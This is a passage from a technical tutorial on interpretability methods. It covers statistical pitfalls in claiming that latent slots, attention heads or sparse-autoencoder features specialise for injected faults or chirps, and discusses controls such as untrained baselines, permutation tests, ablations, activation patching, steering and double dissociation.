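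Finding a different winning slot for each fault is more informative when there are more fault types, because it is less likely to happen by chance. If the draws are independent, the probability is 56% for three faults, 28% for four and 9% for five. Separate winners are less common by chance if one slot has larger values than the others and tends to win for every fault, and more common if the slots act as filters for different frequencies.

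Choosing the slots after seeing the results makes it easier to mistake chance for specialisation. With six slots, a prediction that slot 0 will respond most strongly to drops and slot 1 to oscillations would come true by chance once in 36 times. But 30 of the 36 possible outcomes would let a researcher report afterwards that one slot follows drops and another follows oscillations. Picking the slot with the strongest response also exaggerates that response. If six slots differ only by normally distributed noise, the largest value is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean.

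The usual remedy is to choose the slots on half of the signals and measure their selectivity on the other half. This removes the exaggeration caused by noise in particular signals. It doesn't remove selectivity that arises by chance from the network's weights, since a slot that happens to respond more strongly to slow changes will do so in both halves.

A permutation test has the same limit. In the paired design, every clean signal has a response to the drop and a response to the burst. The experimenter swaps the two labels for a random selection of signals, chooses the strongest slots again, recomputes the selectivity and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. Each repetition has to include the choice of slots, or the test will ignore the effect of choosing them. If the real selectivity exceeds nearly all the shuffled values, the slots distinguish the two faults, but two crude frequency filters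 would also pass this test easily.

### Slot numbers change between training runs

Retraining the network with a new random seed guards against accidents of a single run, but slot 0 in one run needn't correspond to slot 0 in the next. If specialisation is real but the slot order is random, averaging attention by slot number over many runs will give each of six slots about a sixth of the attention and hide the effect. Renumbering the slots so that slot 0 is always the strongest for drops creates the opposite error, because slot 0 will stand out even in pure noise. Matching slots between runs on one set of signals and testing them on another is safer.

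Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied this problem for sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite another model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the language model GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and identical except for the random seed. A feature counted as recurring in another run if some feature there pointed in a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, features recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but many recurred nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. The results were almost the same whether several features could match the same counterpart or matches had to be one-to-one.

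Together, the features that failed to recur occupied a similar part of the activation space in each run, so they were not simply noise, but each run divided that part differently. This is like the rotated code discussed earlier, which spreads two faults over two latents. An experimenter who finds that no single slot recurs should also check whether a pair of slots carries the two faults in every run. If so, the network reliably separates the faults from everything else but not from each other.

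The random seed can affect results more than the design choices under study, as in the image models of Locatello and colleagues. When Holzapfel and colleagues varied a main setting of their extraction method over three orders of magnitude, the setting explained 2% of the variance in one of their scores, while the random seed explained 70%.

The number of runs needed depends on the statistic. If separate winners occur by chance in five-sixths of runs, there is a 40% probability of seeing them in all of five runs, and it would take 17 consecutive successes to bring this below 5%. A stricter criterion, such as a selectivity above 3 for both slots on signals not used to choose them, needs far fewer runs if it is rarely met in networks without specialisation. Its frequency in such networks can be estimated by testing untrained ones.

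### Networks that have learned nothing

The untrained baseline, a network with random weights, has a precedent in work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed comparing the maps before and after randomising the network's weights. If a map looks the same either way, it can't explain what the network learned.

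A random encoder can produce clear patterns. Suppose a signal has 60 patches and a slot's random query gives the patch with the drop a score 3 higher than all the others. The attention weight of that patch is then e³/(e³ + 59), or 25%, compared with 1.7% if all the scores were equal. Large faults produce large differences in score, and with six random queries there is a good chance that at least one scores the drop above the other patches, and another may do the same for the burst.

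Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar effect in language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. Another language model then described what each feature responded to, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted the feature's activity. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the gap was wider in small models.

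In their negative control, every occurrence of a word received fresh random numbers as its input, so no word had a consistent representation, and the scores were near chance, as they should be. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve, or even strengthen, structure already in the input. Artificial signals with large faults have plenty of such structure.

The choice of random weights also affects the comparison. Heap and colleagues tested both the models' initial weights and new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. On some measures, models with the matched weights were closer to the trained model, perhaps because training changes the overall size of the weights. A slot experiment that uses only the initial weights could therefore overstate the importance of training, and running both versions takes little extra effort.

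One measure did separate trained from random models. In trained models, features in later layers became active for a wider variety of words, while in random models they remained tied to one or a few. For injected faults, the closest equivalent is probably to test whether a slot responds to drops of many widths, depths and shapes, since a random filter may react strongly to one kind of drop and miss others.

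*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the features need to be learned. It left the language model intact but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to those values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 in a test of editing the model's behaviour. One baseline let feature directions move up to 37 degrees from their random start, so its features were partly trained. The equivalent test for slots would be to freeze the queries at random values and train everything else. If the same specialisation appears, learning the queries did not cause it.

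Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose 3,200 true features they knew. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all among the most common. These autoencoders still explained about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that a network has found the factors, particularly rare ones such as sensor faults.

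In response to the findings of Heap and colleagues, Yıldırım measured how changing features affected a model's forecasts instead of relying on how interpretable the features looked. In PatchTST, amplifying the ten most active features fivefold changed the forecasts very little. Testing whether a model uses a feature doesn't replace the untrained baseline, because the model could also use a feature that was present before training.

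A slot that fails the comparison with untrained networks may still respond to drops. Failing the comparison means only that the response did not require training, as with the fault readout in *FactoryBench*. Such a slot may be enough for someone who only wants a dropout alarm, but the result would undermine a claim that the training objective led the model to represent sensor failure as a separate factor.

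### A worked example of a failed match

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measurements. An experimenter takes 200 clean signals and adds four disturbances to each, one at a time: a drop, a burst and a rise of the same amplitude as the drop, and a stretch of white noise with the same energy as the burst. The table gives the average distance each slot moves, divided by its usual variation among clean signals.

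| Slot | Drop | Burst | Rise | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The drop and burst columns appear to show clear specialisation. Slot 0 responds 6 times as strongly to drops as to bursts (2.4/0.4), and slot 1 responds 3.6 times as strongly to bursts as to drops (1.8/0.5). The geometric mean of the two selectivities is √(6 × 3.6) ≈ 4.65.

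The faults had equal amplitudes, so the burst had half the energy of the drop. If the responses grow in proportion to amplitude, matching the energies multiplies the burst column by 1.41. The selectivities become 4.2 for slot 0 and 5.1 for slot 1, which reverses their order. Their geometric mean is still 4.65 because the factor cancels, so it is a better summary when nobody knows the right amplitude.

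For a permutation null, the experimenter keeps the drop column fixed and shuffles the burst column among the slots in all 720 orders. This simulates slots whose responses to bursts and drops are unrelated. In 600 of the orders, the two columns have different winners. The geometric mean reaches 4.65 only when the 0.4 lands on slot 0 and the 1.8 on slot 1. The other four values can then be arranged in 24 ways, so p = 24/720 = 0.033, and the match is significant at the usual 5% level.

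The remaining columns suggest instead that the slots act as a pair of filters, slot 0 for slow disturbances and slot 1 for fast ones. Slot 0 moves 2.3 for a rise and 2.4 for a drop, so it barely distinguishes the two. Slot 1 responds almost as strongly to white noise as to an oscillation. The shuffle couldn't detect this because it assumes that a large response to drops is unrelated to the response to bursts. A filter that passes slow changes and blocks fast ones violates that assumption without having learned anything about faults.

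The experimenter then runs the same analysis on 20 untrained encoders, selecting the strongest slots separately for each. Seven reach a geometric mean of at least 4.65. Counting the trained network as one of the 21, the p-value is (7 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.38. Separation this strong is common without training, so the table is not evidence that the training objective produced it.

The result would be more convincing if slot 0 moved 0.6 for a rise, a selectivity of 4 for drops over rises, if slot 1 responded just as weakly to noise, and if none of the 20 untrained encoders matched the trained one. That would give p = 1/21 = 0.048, the lowest value possible with 20 untrained networks. The experimenter would still have to repeat the training with new seeds, because the result would describe only one trained network.

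## Attention heads that look at an injected signal

The tests so far measured how far each slot moves when a fault appears. Many researchers, including Li and colleagues, instead plot a network's attention over the signal and check whether it falls on the injected part. These maps are quick to make, and *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that people still widely use attention weights to debug models. A map shows where a head takes its input from, but finding out whether the network uses that input requires another experiment.

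### What an attention map leaves out

A transformer cuts its input into pieces, such as patches of a signal or an image, and represents each piece as a vector. Several heads work side by side in every layer. For each piece i, a head computes weights α_ij and outputs

o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j,

where v_j is a vector computed from piece j. The network transforms this output, adds it to the existing vector for piece i and passes on the sum. An attention map shows only the weights, either for one i or averaged over all of them.

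The map therefore omits the content, v_j. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.7 to the patch with a drop and spreads the remaining 0.3 over clean patches. If the drop patch has a vector of length 0.1 and the clean patches all have the same vector, of length 2, the drop patch contributes 0.07 to the output and the clean patches contribute 0.6. The map would look like that of a drop detector, although about 90% of the output comes from the clean patches.

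Positions become less reliable in deeper layers. After the first layer, the vector for a patch contains information from other patches, so a head that attends to the drop's position may be collecting something from another part of the signal. Some patches also attract attention for no obvious reason. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that a few outliers dominate the maps of several modern image transformers and hide the meaningful regions. It recommends treating maps as qualitative pictures.

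A map also omits everything that happens after the head. Later layers may not use the head's output, other heads may supply the same information, and information can bypass the head because its output is added to its input. Attention rollout, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as a standard method for transformers, accounts for depth and the bypass, but not for the content. It averages each layer's matrix of attention weights, A, with the identity matrix, I, and multiplies the resulting matrices (A + I)/2 across layers.

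### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers argued in 2019 over how much these omissions matter. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They mainly tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention and its importance according to gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also found very different weights that gave almost the same predictions. In one negative review, the network attended to "waste", but shifting the attention to "was" left the prediction unchanged.

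Mixing probably explains part of the low correlation. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network and picked new ones for each text, so no trained network had produced the new weights. A second explanation also doesn't make the first one wrong. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to attend differently while making similar predictions. They then used the weights from each network to guide a simpler model that processes each word in isolation.

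For diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, this simpler model had an F1 score of 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with the alternative ones and 0.40 with equal weights, so the original weights carried information about which words matter. For distinguishing two types of anaemia, however, the alternative weights worked as well as the original ones. On some tasks, attention was hardly needed. A network forced to weight all words equally scored 0.960 at sorting news articles, compared with 0.964 for learned attention.

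Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers and concluded, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, that attention "noisily predicts" how important an input is but isn't a fail-safe indicator. In transformers, the mismatch between attention and importance can be large. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) found that, in a network trained on a number-theory problem, the input position with the largest causal effect received almost no attention, while one of the two most attended positions was not among the ten most influential.

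### Heads that attend to chirps

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* (Bahador, 2025) combines attention maps with ablations on an injected signal. The signal is a chirp, a tone whose frequency slides up or down. Chirp-like patterns in EEG recordings can reveal how a seizure develops. A companion paper, *Chirp Localization via Fine-Tuned Transformer Model* (2025), describes the 100,000 artificial spectrograms, which are images of a signal's strength at each frequency over time. The chirps sweep linearly or exponentially, and the generation process adds Gaussian noise and smoothing. The images also include titles, axis labels and colour bars, which are irrelevant to the task.

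Bahador fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer, with 12 layers of 12 heads each, to predict a chirp's start time, start frequency and end frequency. Bahador then inspected the attention maps by eye and called a head monosemantic if it attended to only one kind of feature.

Some heads in layer 4 and layers 6 to 11 attended only to the chirp. Several heads in the first four layers attended only to text, the colour bar, or the edges and corners of the plot.

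Bahador next removed each of the 144 heads in turn by setting the weights that compute its attention and content to zero. The mean squared error rose by 0.11% on average for heads in layers 1 to 3 and by 0.34% for heads in layer 6. Bahador takes the threefold difference as a sign that the deeper heads matter more to the task. Both effects are tiny, since 0.34% more squared error makes the typical error only 0.17% larger. Part of the increase may also be a side effect of the method. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, warn that zeroing a head can put later layers into states that never occur in normal operation.

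Bahador suggests two explanations for the small effects in the early layers. Other heads may compensate for the missing one, or the missing head may have carried information of little use to the task. Both explanations could also apply to the chirp heads, and removing one head at a time can't distinguish them. Suppose n heads contribute equally to an estimate of how far the chirp's start time is from its average. Removing k of them takes away k/n of the estimate and adds (k/n)² of the start time's variance to the squared error. Removing one of ten heads adds 1% of the variance, while removing all ten adds 100%. Heads that are essential as a group can therefore seem almost irrelevant when removed one at a time, even if none of them compensates for another. If the chirp heads are of little use, removing all of them together should also have little effect.

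The ablations allow one comparison between attention and importance. The increases in layer 6 had a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points. If this is the spread across the layer's 12 heads, the chirp heads can't have mattered much more than the others. Even if the layer had only one chirp head, its effect could exceed the average of the other 11 by at most about 0.07 points, or roughly a fifth.

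Bahador excluded the class token from the maps. The network makes its prediction from this single extra vector, which collects information from the patches. Without it, the maps show how patches attend to one another but not which patches the class token uses. Bahador also rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, so a head with weights between 0.0050 and 0.0052 shows as much contrast as one with weights between 0 and 0.5. As a result, the maps don't show how strongly a head concentrates on the chirp.

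The study injects only one type of signal, a chirp, so it can't test whether a head responds specifically to chirps. A head that attends to any bright streak, or to anything that stands out from the noise, would produce the same maps. Injecting steady tones, clicks and patches of noise with the same energy as the chirp would distinguish these cases. A head that seems to detect titles may instead attend to the top of the image. Moving the titles would show which it does. Running the original network on the same images would show whether the chirp heads existed before fine-tuning.

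### A head drawn to text on X-rays

Heads can attend to a conspicuous feature without any training on the task. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found such a head in a network trained on the general images of ImageNet, not on X-rays. Hospitals often stamp text in the corner of a chest X-ray, and a classifier could learn to rely on this text and neglect the lungs. The researchers searched 144 heads for unusually concentrated attention from the class token. Head 10 in layer 8 (L8H10) put up to 35% of its attention on a single patch, compared with 12% for the next highest head. In 123 of 200 X-rays, it gave patches in the top left corner more than twice as much attention, on average, as patches in the centre.

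To test whether the text was responsible, Muhumuza and Kalenzi first covered the corner with uniform grey. Attention to the lungs rose almost eightfold, but attention to the corner also rose, because contrast-sensitive heads attend to a flat grey patch. The researchers therefore switched to inpainting, which fills the region by continuing the surrounding texture. Attention to the corner then fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by an average factor of 1.52 in the 123 images where the head had favoured the corner, and barely changed (0.99) in the other 77.

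The second group works like a sham insertion, since the same editing had little effect there. This is good evidence that the head attends to the corner because of something in it, not only because of its position. Some of the rise in attention to the lungs is automatic, because attention weights add up to one. The corner held about 15% of the attention in the 123 images, and redistributing that proportionally would raise attention to every other region by about 17%.

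It is less certain that the head detects text. It attended more to a blank grey square than to the text the square replaced, so it isn't selective for text. Muhumuza and Kalenzi call it both an "annotation-reader" and a "corner-contrast detector", and the second name fits their results better. Injecting real text, scrambled text and plain shapes of equal contrast, in the corner and elsewhere, would test this directly.

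They also removed the head from two classifiers that other people had fine-tuned on chest X-rays. In one of these, they then removed two more heads along with it. The table gives the share of images whose predicted diagnosis changed:

| Heads removed | All images | Head favours corner | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| L8H10, first classifier | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| L8H10, second classifier | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
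| Three heads, first classifier | 10.0% | 9.8% | 11.7% |

None of the differences between the two groups of images was significant. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many heads carry the annotation signal redundantly, so tests of the network's output can't detect it. But the results fit equally well with classifiers that don't use the annotations. The inpainting changed where the head attends, which is evidence that the head responds to the change, but not that the classifier uses the annotations. The researchers removed three heads to decide between the two explanations, but they had chosen two of them for their focused attention, not for attending to annotations. The numbers are also small. The first row is based on ten changed predictions and is compatible with a true difference of about six percentage points in either direction.

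A more direct test would be to inpaint the text and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it doesn't, the text has no measurable influence for other heads to carry. If it does, but removing L8H10 still makes no difference, it becomes much more plausible that other heads also carry the text's influence.

### Comparing a head with its neighbours

Removing L8H10 changed 5% of the diagnoses, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing the effect of removing other heads. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) included such a control in all their experiments in *Head Pursuit*. They ranked heads in language models by how well a set of words, such as country names, accounted for each head's output, and then reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs. For comparison, they did the same to ten random sets of heads, each of which excluded the selected heads and had the same number of heads in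 each layer as the selected set.

In the language model Mistral-7B, reversing eight heads, or 0.8% of the total, noticeably lowered the score on questions whose answer is a country. Scores on other questions declined more gradually, and reversing the random heads had no significant effect. Basile and colleagues also tested heads chosen by a simpler method, and scores on both kinds of question fell equally. Those heads mattered more than random ones but weren't specific to countries. A comparison with random heads can show that the chosen heads matter, but showing that they are selective also requires a second task.

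Matching by layer is important because the effect of removing a head can depend on its depth, as in the chirp study. For L8H10, the matched controls are the other 11 heads in layer 8. Even if removing L8H10 had the largest effect of the 12, the p-value would be 1/12, or about 0.083. For three heads in three different layers, there are 11³ = 1,331 matched sets, which allow a much stricter test if researchers draw enough of them. With only ten random sets, the p-value can't be lower than 1/11.

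In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) questioned whether a head is a meaningful unit. The vision transformer they studied joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one vector. They estimated how much each number in this vector contributed to the predicted class and added up the contributions within each head. They then measured how unevenly the heads contributed, from 0 (all equally) to 1 (one head contributes everything), and compared the result with random groupings of the same numbers. The real heads contributed only slightly more unevenly than the random groups, and the difference was smaller than the usual variation among images.

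Melander and colleagues conclude that attention heads are "minimally specialized". Their result suggests that a few heads rarely dominate the decision about an image, but it doesn't rule out specialised heads, because 12 equally important heads with different functions would score 0. For injected signals, the same control would compare the most selective head with the most selective random group. If the random groups respond to chirps just as selectively, the division into heads doesn't explain the selectivity.

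They also found that removing an entire attention layer lowered performance by only about 10%, because much of the information bypasses the layer. Removing one head should therefore have a weak effect, even if no other head holds a copy of its information.

Unlike the chirp study, *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) used several types of signal. Tao and Barkeshli trained transformers to predict the next output of pseudorandom-number generators, which produce random-looking sequences by a fixed rule. One type of generator computes s_i = (a·s_{i−1} + c) mod m and outputs only the leading bits of s_i. Another, called XSLRR, also scrambles the bits by shifting, combining and rotating them. The researchers removed each head in turn by setting its content vectors to zero. In the last layer, removing head 0 or head 6 substantially reduced accuracy on the first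 type and barely affected XSLRR, while removing head 3 or head 5 did the reverse.

This is a double dissociation, so neither general importance nor one generator being easier to disrupt can explain the effect of either pair. Tao and Barkeshli chose these four heads as examples after removing every head, so measuring them again on fresh sequences would make the result firmer. The equivalent test in the chirp study would be to train the network to locate both chirps and steady tones, choose the chirp heads from their maps, and check whether removing them raises the error only for chirps.

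## Removing, swapping and steering internal components

Injecting a drop into a signal shows whether a latent slot responds to drops. To find out what the network uses the slot for, an experimenter has to change the slot while keeping the signal fixed. If h is the part of the network that turns the latents z into an output, the effect of changing slot j is h(z′) − h(z), where z′ equals z except in that slot. This effect can be zero for a slot that responds strongly to drops and large for one that doesn't respond to them.

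Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained ten recurrent networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a context cue. Each network reads a signal step by step and keeps a hidden state of 256 numbers. One direction in the hidden state predicted the context almost perfectly (R² above 0.999), but removing it at every step changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. The networks therefore don't depend on this one direction. Since the task requires the context, they must also get it from other directions or directly from the input.

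Editing a model's latent slots can also fail to change its output. In *Latent Molecular Rollout Towards Causal World Models*, Wang (2026) studied a language model that uses six latent slots to predict the acidity of molecules. Wang edited the slots until the model's internal state nearly matched a chosen target state, then had the model write out a molecule. In 80 attempts, the output changed once with one decoding method and never with another. Changing the final state directly had no effect, but these changes were typically at most 1.6% of the state's size, so larger ones might have worked.

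### Four ways to change a slot

Suppose slot 2 holds a single number, z₂, which is 3 for signals with a drop and 1 for clean signals and signals with an oscillation. The network computes a drop score, 2z₂ − 4, and reports a drop if the score is positive. The experimenter runs the network on a signal and overwrites z₂ before the later layers use it.

| Change to slot 2 | Signal | New value | Drop score |
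|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 1 | −2 |
| None | Drop | 3 | 2 |
| Zeroing | Drop | 0 | −4 |
| Mean replacement | Drop | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| Swap with the clean version | Drop | 1 | −2 |
| Swap with the drop version | Clean | 3 | 2 |
| Steering at natural strength | Clean | 3 | 2 |
| Steering at five times that strength | Clean | 11 | 18 |

Zeroing is the simplest method, but a zero doesn't necessarily mean "no drop". Here the clean value is 1, so zeroing gives a lower score than any real signal does. Mean replacement uses the slot's average over the dataset, which is 1.67 if the three regimes are equally common. That is less extreme, but no signal in the example produces it either.

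In swapping, also called activation patching or an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on a signal with a drop, stores the value of slot 2, then runs the network on the clean version and inserts the stored value. Injected faults suit this method well because the two signals differ only in the fault. The experimenter should also insert the value from a version with an oscillation, which should leave the drop score unchanged.

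An experimenter needs to swap values in both directions to find out whether a slot is sufficient for a report and whether it's necessary. Suppose slots 2 and 6 both mark drops, and the network reports a drop if either slot does. Writing the drop value into slot 2 of a clean signal produces a false report, so slot 2 is sufficient. Restoring the clean value of slot 2 in a signal with a drop doesn't change the report, because slot 6 still marks the drop, so slot 2 isn't necessary.

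Steering adds a multiple of a fixed direction to the slot. The direction is usually the average difference between signals with and without the factor, which is 2 in the example. Steering can test whether the output changes gradually with the slot, but it doesn't limit the strength to the range that real signals produce.

### Double dissociation and its critics

Neuropsychologists came to treat the double dissociation as the standard of proof for separate functions, because neither general importance nor an easily disrupted task can explain it. Saha and colleagues turn it into a number, the double dissociation index (DDI):

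DDI = max(0, min(own₁, own₂) − max(side₁, side₂)).

Here own₁ is the accuracy lost on task 1 when the component for task 1 is removed, and side₁ is the accuracy lost on the task that a removal should leave unaffected. If removing slot 2 lowers accuracy by 40 points on drops and 5 on oscillations, and removing slot 5 lowers it by 30 on oscillations and 10 on drops, the DDI is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Because the formula uses the smaller intended effect and the larger side effect, a strong result from one ablation can't make up for a poor result from the other.

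The main objection is that networks without separate modules can show the same pattern. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, damaged a network that had learned to read words and found opposite deficits for concrete and abstract words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the concrete words had more semantic features, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and relied less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore impaired abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections impaired concrete words more, although both kinds of word used both sets.

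The same thing can happen with slots. Suppose slot A supplies 70% of the evidence for a drop and 30% of the evidence for an oscillation, and slot B supplies the rest. The evidence for a full-strength fault adds up to 1, and the network reports a fault when the evidence reaches 0.5.

| Fault and strength | Intact | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop, 1.0 | 1.00, found | 0.30, missed | 0.70, found |
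| Oscillation, 1.0 | 1.00, found | 0.70, found | 0.30, missed |
| Drop, 0.6 | 0.60, found | 0.18, missed | 0.42, missed |
| Oscillation, 0.6 | 0.60, found | 0.42, missed | 0.18, missed |

When the faults are at full strength, the DDI is 1, which indicates a perfect dissociation. At strength 0.6 it is 0, because removing either slot makes the network miss both faults. Both slots help detect both faults, to different degrees, but the threshold made each slot look responsible for only one. Testing weaker faults reveals this, as does reporting the underlying score along with the yes-or-no answer.

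Chance can also produce a dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations come only from the tails of a bell curve. If removing any of eight slots harms both tasks equally on average, but the difference between the two losses varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points, the slot that looks most specialised for drops will show a difference of about 6 points on average. The slot that looks most specialised for oscillations will show a difference of about the same size in the opposite direction. As with selectivity, the experimenter should choose the slots on one set of signals and test them on another.

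Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, defends part of the traditional inference. In his simulations, networks that spread all their processing over the same units produced only single dissociations, once he excluded very small networks, in which individual neurons act as modules. He thinks he and Plaut disagree mainly about terminology. He also describes an exception, in which damage throughout a distributed network dissociates frequent items that break the general rule from rare items that follow it. An experimenter should therefore be careful when interpreting a dissociation between two faults if one is more common in training and the other is easier to learn.

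Bullinaria also warns about "resource artefacts". Two tasks may depend on the same resource but decline at different rates, so that one suffers more from light damage and the other from heavy damage. If slot 2 contains much more of the code than slot 5, removing slot 2 does heavy damage while removing slot 5 does only light damage. Removing a quarter, half and then all of each slot would show whether the pattern depends on the amount removed.

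A double dissociation is much better evidence than a single ablation. It shows that the network relies on the two components to different degrees for the two tasks, in the conditions tested. It does not establish the stronger claim that each component serves only one task.

### Modules that no single unit reveals

A failed test can also mislead. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks and compared two tasks that should have little in common. In one, the network must respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and in the other, it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. They then searched for one part of the hidden state for each task, giving the search more freedom in three stages. At first a part could contain only whole units, then the search could rotate the hidden state before dividing it, and finally it could use any invertible linear map within a limit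 on distortion. To test a part, they set it to zero at every step, mapped the state back and measured accuracy on 500 new trials per task.

| Parts consist of | DDI, softplus networks | DDI, tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus and tanh are the functions that the units apply to their inputs. In the tanh networks, a trained search for a better assignment of whole units reached only 0.08. Anyone who had tested only whole units would have concluded that these networks mix the two tasks.

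The subspace results are stronger than they look, because even a perfect dissociation would give a DDI below 1. The researchers counted a response as correct if it fell within a tenth of a circle on either side of the target, so random responses would be right about 20% of the time. The intact networks were right on more than 95% of trials, so the highest DDI to expect is about 0.75 to 0.8.

A failed slot test therefore doesn't by itself show that the network can't separate the faults. If drops and oscillations each move both slot 2 and slot 5, the code doesn't give each fault its own slot, but it may still represent them along separate directions that combine several slots, as the rotated code does. To rule that out, an experimenter would also have to search for such directions and find none.

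Searching for a rotation of 256 dimensions means setting 32,640 free parameters, and rotating eight slots of 128 numbers each takes more than half a million. The search also needs labels. If a linear readout can recover both faults, some linear map will put each in its own coordinate, so finding that map adds little by itself. It doesn't show that the network arranged the faults this way "without supervision", because the experimenter supplied the arrangement. The new evidence comes from the ablation, which tests whether the later computation depends on the two directions separately.

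Saha and colleagues also made choices that favour a high score. During the search, they kept the version that did best on a proxy for the dissociation, and the 0.47 matches the highest value across all the subspace sizes and distortion limits they tried.

However, their controls make it unlikely that the separation is an artifact of the search. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average DDI of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled targets. For pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, the DDI never exceeded 0.052, even with the most favourable settings. The equivalent for injected faults would be to learn the subspaces from some depths and positions, test them on others, and repeat the search with shuffled fault labels.

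A network can also have the opposite mismatch, with visibly separate parts that don't divide the work. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks from two groups of 100 neurons, gave each group its own handwritten digit, and varied the number of connections between the groups. On two of their three measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections were present. Dividing a code into slots therefore doesn't guarantee that the slots have different functions. Béna and Goodman also found that a retrained readout could identify the digits very well even when the recurrent weights were random, so they had to narrow the readout's input to five neurons to measure what training had added.

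### Steering one concept and moving several

Measuring how ablating a feature affects two tasks doesn't show how it affects a third. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with four concepts at once. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (three values) and domain (four values, including news and fantasy). They then used several kinds of sparse autoencoder to examine two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

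The features looked well separated according to their DCI scores. Most features were informative about only one concept, and simple readouts could recover every concept. Completeness was weak because each concept was typically spread over about ten features. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering might fail to change the intended concept, but they did not expect it to change other concepts.

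For each concept value, they took the feature that correlated with it best and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They also added back the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors couldn't be mistaken for effects of steering. Readouts on the model's last layer measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. Selectivity is the change in the intended value divided by the sum of the changes in the values of all other concepts. The table gives the mean over features, with the best feature in brackets, when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in training:

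| Type of autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| Top-K | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Trained on differences between paired inputs | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |

For every type, the unintended changes added up to more than the intended one on average, but they were spread over many values. A sentiment value is compared with eight values of other concepts, so a feature that moved every value equally would score about 0.13. A score of 0.29 means the intended value moved more than twice as much as the average unrelated one. The features therefore control their concepts better than chance, but far from precisely.

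Mueller and colleagues also steered pairs of features together. The combined effect nearly equalled the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. But features whose effects add can still each affect several outcomes, as can two faults injected into one signal, so an experiment on slots also needs to measure the effect of every intervention on every outcome.

The selectivity scores come from features set to five times their natural maximum, and weaker steering might have caused fewer side effects. The choice of feature also matters, because the feature that best detects a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output. Both problems also apply to slots. The slot that responds most to an injected drop is an obvious candidate for steering, but the classifier may rely on a different one.

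### When every ablation does harm

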